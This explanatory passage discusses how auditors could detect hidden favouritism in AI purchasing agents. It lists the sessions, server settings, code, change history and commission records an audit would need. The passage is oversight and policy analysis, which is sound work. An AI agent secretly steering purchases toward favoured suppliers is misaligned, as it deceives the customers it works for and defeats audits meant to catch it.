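Giving an auditor confidential access answers most of these objections. The auditor reads everything, promises secrecy and publishes only the findings, so attackers, suppliers and competitors learn very little. The AI Act offers a model, since it requires authorities that obtain source code under it to protect trade secrets. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, who supports the FRONTIER Act and wants a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

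If vendors in such a market choose and pay their verifiers, a verifier that finds too much favouritism may lose business. Public disclosure also lets far more people examine the material than an audit does, and ordinary users found the February 2025 instruction in Grok's prompt. Vendors could sensibly publish the prompts and tool definitions that already reach customers' machines and give auditors the rest.

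### What an auditor would need to see

An auditor looking for a loyalty in the purchasing agent would need at least four kinds of material, so access to a prompt file would not be enough.

- **Assembled requests.** The auditor needs complete sessions, including text added midway and requests to subagents, from several customers. The vendor can remove personal data but has to leave the suppliers' identities recognisable, since otherwise nobody could tell whom the text favours. The auditor should choose the sessions, because a vendor would choose harmless ones.
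- **Server-side settings.** The auditor needs the downloaded prompts, ranking weights and feature flags for each customer and date, and not only today's defaults.
- **Code.** The auditor needs the code of the tools as well as the code that calls them, and a working copy to run with invented suppliers. The auditor also needs technical proof that customers are using the same version.
- **Change history.** This should show every edit with its author, reviewer and stated reason, including edits that the vendor later reversed.

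An audit also requires that the vendor kept the material. If the harness never saved the seven chair offers it discarded, an auditor can't recover them a year later, so a contract would need to specify what the vendor must keep and for how long.

Software records can't show whether A paid for its advantage. To find out, the auditor would need the vendor's commission agreements and a list of the companies that the vendor or its owners have a stake in.

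A company ordering chairs may be too small a customer to obtain all this. A federal agency has more bargaining power, and under the budget office's memo it can already ask for system prompts and a vendor's other controls. It could specify tool definitions, settings and orchestration code in the same request without waiting for Congress. But the memo advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. A vendor would therefore probably resist handing over its code, and might accept confidential inspection at most.
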